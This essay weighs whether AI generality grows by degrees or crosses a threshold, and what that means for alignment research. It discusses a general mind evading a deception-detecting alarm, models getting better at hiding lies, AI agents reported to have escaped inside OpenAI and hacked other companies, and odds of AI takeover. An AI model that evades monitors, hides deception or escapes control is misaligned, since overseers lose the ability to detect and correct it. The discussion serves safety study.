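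Some things that people know well are new to a model because nobody has written them down. A carpenter knows how hard to press on a hand plane, and an office manager knows which supplier always delivers late. A client who asks a designer for "something like last time, but warmer" relies on an understanding that may not be in any file. This could be one reason models do better at research mathematics, where nearly everything that matters is written down, than at freelance work.

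### Has general intelligence arrived?

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another essay on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the answer depends on what one means by the term. It points out that computers didn't begin to play chess at a human level on any exact day, although they clearly had reached that level by the time they could easily beat the world champion. In the summer of 2025, it guessed that GPT-5 was still less general at reasoning than a human child, and that the world was perhaps halfway between a time when people were obviously more intelligent than AI and a time when the answer would depend on the task. The results of late 2026 fit the later stage much better.

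Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AI already has human-level general intelligence, which they define as requiring breadth and depth but not perfection. They don't count a blunder or a missing skill against a model any more than against a person, since no person can do everything. Critics can no longer reply that models have breadth but can't learn a simple new game, a reply that was open to them when Chen and colleagues published early in 2026 and models still scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

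Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, where answers are easy to check, and open-ended ones. A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid or a player has finished a level of a game, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts at such tasks. They can't do that with a business strategy, which may take years to succeed or fail.

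Attempts to have AI do research partly support them. In tests that R&D World described in September, AI agents had six days and $3,000 each to produce a scientific paper. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and their papers got scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

It is less certain that the gap is growing. Success on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months. Its freelance projects are fairly open-ended, although each has a brief and a finished product that reviewers can compare with a professional's. Scores can also mislead about the gap in either direction. A model that has reached 100 per cent on a set of games can't score any higher, so its freelance score will seem to catch up even if its ability to solve verifiable problems is growing faster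 than before.

The two positions are largely compatible. A mind could have enough breadth and depth to satisfy Chen and colleagues and still be much worse at open-ended work than at mathematics. The positions would conflict more directly over a task such as learning a job that has no manual. Most people are noticeably better at a new job after six months than in their first week, because they remember what went wrong and get to know their colleagues. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which suggests that it could not have improved this way by itself. Later models can keep notes and summaries, which are enough for a game that takes a few hundred moves. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the Remote Labor Index measures whether they are enough for half a year in an office.

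## What changes for AI safety if generality comes in degrees?

Researchers who work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, can test their methods only on existing systems, but they need those methods to keep working on later systems that will be more capable and more general. If generality grows by degrees, each new system should resemble the one before, and most lessons should carry over. If a system starts to work differently once it becomes general, researchers may be spending years learning lessons that won't carry over.

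### Lessons that might not carry over

Ruthenis, who bases the threshold view on Turing-completeness, expects many lessons from AI systems below the threshold to fail above it. In this view, a system below the threshold relies on a large but fixed stock of learned routines. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that appears inside such a system whenever it deceives someone, and they build an alarm to detect that pattern. A general mind could work out a new way to deceive people that doesn't involve the pattern, without setting off the alarm.

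Good habits could fail for the same reason. Developers might train a model to reject plans that resemble harmful examples from its training. Once the model thinks about the world in new terms, a harmful plan may no longer resemble the examples it learned from. The model might also reason its way out of the habit, much as people use exposure therapy to get rid of a phobia.

Researchers could in theory practise on a general system that is too weak to be dangerous, but Ruthenis thinks they would probably fail to recognise one, because its old routines would still produce nearly everything they observed. Tests of behaviour might not help either, since a model that plays a new game well may only be blending strategies from similar games. Founding a new science would be much stronger evidence, but Ruthenis thinks any system able to do that on request would already be too powerful to control.

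Even if general minds do work differently, some safety methods could still work on them because those methods don't depend on how a system thinks. A bank can require two employees to approve each large transfer without knowing how thieves reason. Similarly, a company can limit which computers an AI agent can reach. A capable enough system might get around those limits, but that danger comes from its capability, which can grow just as much if generality comes in degrees.

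### Warnings that might not help

On the degree view, dangerous behaviour should appear first in a mild form. A model that could one day deceive its developers skilfully will first do it clumsily, so they can catch it and test remedies.

Events in 2026 support part of this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. The failure was serious, but people survived it and could study it. An early warning is useful only to people who hear about it in time, and OpenAI did not disclose this one until the end of July. Outsiders learned only in August that the failure was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

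Gradual change can also be fast. If the length of the tasks that models can manage grows tenfold in a year, a team that spends a year studying one model will publish its results when the newest models can manage tasks ten times as long.

A smooth average can also hide an abrupt change in one ability. Suppose that breaking into a well-defended network takes 100 steps, one mistake ruins the attempt, and each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

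| Model | Success at one step | Success at all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0.02% |
| B | 96% | 1.7% |
| C | 98% | 13% |
| D | 99% | 37% |
| E | 99.5% | 61% |

Between models B and E, success at a single step rises by less than four percentage points, while success at the whole attack goes from rare to likely. If the whole attack were one of 100 abilities in an index, its higher success rate would raise the average by about 0.6 points. Developers who watched only the average would miss this change, but they could predict it by measuring success at each step.

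Mild failures may also become harder to see as models improve. If researchers catch a new model lying less often than the old one, it may have become more honest or better at hiding its lies.

### Blue cars and red cars

Yudkowsky imagines someone trying to make AI safe by building a system that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. He compares this to wanting a system that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Staying in lane and judging when to brake take the same skills whatever the colour of the car. Developers would have to add something to stop the system driving red cars, and if that addition failed, the system would drive them as well as it drives blue ones.

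He also describes the opposite mistake of believing that even tic-tac-toe requires a general mind. Deep Blue and AlphaGo played much harder games well without one.

Whether a system can have one ability without another depends on how much they rely on the same underlying processes, which is hard to judge from appearances. In Yudkowsky's example, commanding a ship and working as a smith both require a person to plan in stages and to correct movements as they happen. The same parts of the brain may do this in both cases, even though an ancient Greek would have seen little in common between the two jobs.

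Many of the cases that matter for safety lie in between. One proposal is to build an AI that only makes predictions and never acts. But to predict what a skilled engineer would do next, it has to know a good deal about engineering, and anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking for the next step and carrying it out. The ability to predict is therefore close to the ability to act. It is easier to imagine a system that designs excellent alloys but understands little about people, because facts about metal don't help much with persuasion. Such a system could be safe in that respect as long as it doesn't study people.

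The distance between two abilities depends on how quickly a system can learn, as well as on what it can already do. Safety researchers could measure this distance by choosing a dangerous skill that a model lacks, giving the model the relevant books and a fixed amount of practice in a secure setting, and seeing how far it gets. If generality comes in degrees, we would expect some skills to take an hour, some to take months, and others to be out of reach without new training.

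Ruthenis expects much less variety. A system that can invent a new field of mathematics has to handle completely unfamiliar concepts, and Ruthenis thinks the same ability would let it invent deception. One reader objected that excellent mathematicians can be poor at social manipulation. That is a fair point about skill, but such mathematicians can still learn to deceive people better.

Some abilities of recent AI systems are close together and others are further apart. Yudkowsky and his co-authors write that Anthropic "stumbled upon" hacking ability worthy of a nation state in its model Mythos. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes most of the same work as finding one to exploit, so these tasks are quite like driving blue and red cars. The same researchers might well check training runs and write the software that runs finished models, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace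 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the checks and failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for that software.

### The argument from evolution

Some researchers expect a sudden jump in AI because they think humans went through one. Natural selection improved brains slowly for hundreds of millions of years. Then, in a tiny fraction of that time, people went from stone tools to spacecraft. In 2022 Nate Soares called the AI equivalent a *sharp left turn*. He expected a system's abilities to start working in many new areas at once, while the training that had kept its goals in line stopped working. Humans are again the example, since evolution selected us for having descendants, yet we invented contraception.

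The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. An animal passes on its genes, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Pope estimated that a brain that updates itself twice a second takes about 1.2 billion learning steps in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one. Cumulative culture then let people pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, each generation would pass on the equivalent of more than 100,000 steps.

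The estimate is very rough. It treats a change in a brain and a change in a gene pool as equally valuable, and it doesn't account for how much of what children learn their parents already knew. But even if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still be about 100 times faster than evolution. The estimate also fits the evidence that human brains reached their present size long before farming and cities.

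AI developers put most of their computing power into a single long training run. They don't let a system learn for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to its design and start again. Pope concluded that AI therefore has no comparable store of lost learning to release suddenly, and that human evolution gives us no reason to expect a jump.

Language models have a milder version of the same bottleneck, since what a model works out in one conversation is lost to other conversations unless someone saves it. If millions of copies could pool everything they learned each day, progress might speed up a great deal. But companies already train new models partly on the output of old ones, which passes on some of this learning every few months, so I expect pooling to bring a smaller gain than humans got from culture.

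Pope's reply removes one reason to expect a jump, but it doesn't rule one out. He wrote that AI could still advance very fast if AI systems did AI research or sought out new training data. He thought people could study both possibilities in advance, and he expected alignment methods to keep working. As support, he listed eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings. But most of those advances made training cheaper or more stable, so they are a weak test of what would happen if a system began to think in a new way.

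The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in January 2025 and drew a narrower lesson from human history. People built science and technology without being given new training data, by producing ideas, picking out the good ones and building on them. Byrnes expects the dangerous change to come when AI can do the same, because it will then meet choices that its training never covered. This version of the argument survives Pope's objection because it depends on what human learners can do, not on how evolution produced them. It also fits the degree view, because a system could learn a little on its own before it learned a lot.

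### What METR's trend measures

The best-known record of how steadily AI improves comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI agents. They fit a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

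*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)*ᵇ*)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *H* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has a one-in-three chance at a 54-hour task and an 80 per cent chance at one that takes just under seven hours.

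Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or grow roughly tenfold a year. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Growth has sped up, since Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, predicted that the slower pace would probably return in 2026 or 2027.

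Forecasters can make some use of the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, although this estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, then thought the forecast much too low. The November figure of 27 hours suggests that the forecast was quite good, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

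The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

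### What a steady trend leaves open

A time horizon measures how long a task a model can manage within one family of tasks, so it is a measure of capability rather than generality. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of paid work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

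AI models look much less capable on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated from benchmark scores that the best models of September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. That is 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's own research work. Part of the gap may come from the choice of 80 per cent. If more than a fifth of researchers' requests are impossible or hopelessly unclear, no agent could succeed that often. The agents look better by a less strict standard. Udinmwen reports that they completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours.

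Even within METR's own tasks, results are less even than the smooth curve suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task it always failed could become easy for the next model without changing the overall trend.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those on a thermometer. On METR's chart, a rise from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from ten to twenty. We can usually say that one model is better than another, but a straight line on the chart doesn't show that the underlying ability grew smoothly.

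The trend counts against one simple version of the threshold view, in which a single model suddenly becomes far more capable than all earlier ones. Greenblatt noted in 2025 that even much larger training runs had not produced any very large jumps. The trend is weaker evidence against Ruthenis, who expects a new way of thinking to start small and make little visible difference at first.

### Predictions from 2023

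In 2023 Ruthenis believed that language models were not generally intelligent and that making them larger would not change this. One reader predicted instead that they would get better at reasoning about new problems more or less continuously. The reader's prediction has held up better. Successive models have become able to learn unfamiliar games and prove famous conjectures, and nobody can point to the release at which they became general. Ruthenis could reply that companies also changed how they train models, so size alone did not cause the improvement, or that the real threshold is still ahead. But it is very hard to test for a threshold that models could cross without anyone noticing.

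Ruthenis also expected that any AI able to contribute to intellectual progress would bring the full set of dangers. AI now contributes a great deal, and people have not lost control of the world. The agents that escaped at OpenAI make this less reassuring and also count against Pope's expectation that alignment methods would mostly keep working.

Pope was right to single out AI research by AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this had begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that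 METR had found most informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Researchers who doubt that a sudden jump is necessary can still expect great danger soon. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated the chance that, before 2029, AI would rapidly improve itself until it was better than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil put it at about 20 per cent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that a serious plan is needed even at the lower figure.

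Paul Christiano is a clearer case, because Ruthenis named him in 2023 as someone who did not share the threshold view. In 2018 Christiano predicted a "slow" take-off, in which the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. That would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the current rate. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance, unless companies slow down, of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. AI that arrived that soon would come before the four years of rapid growth that were supposed to give people warning.
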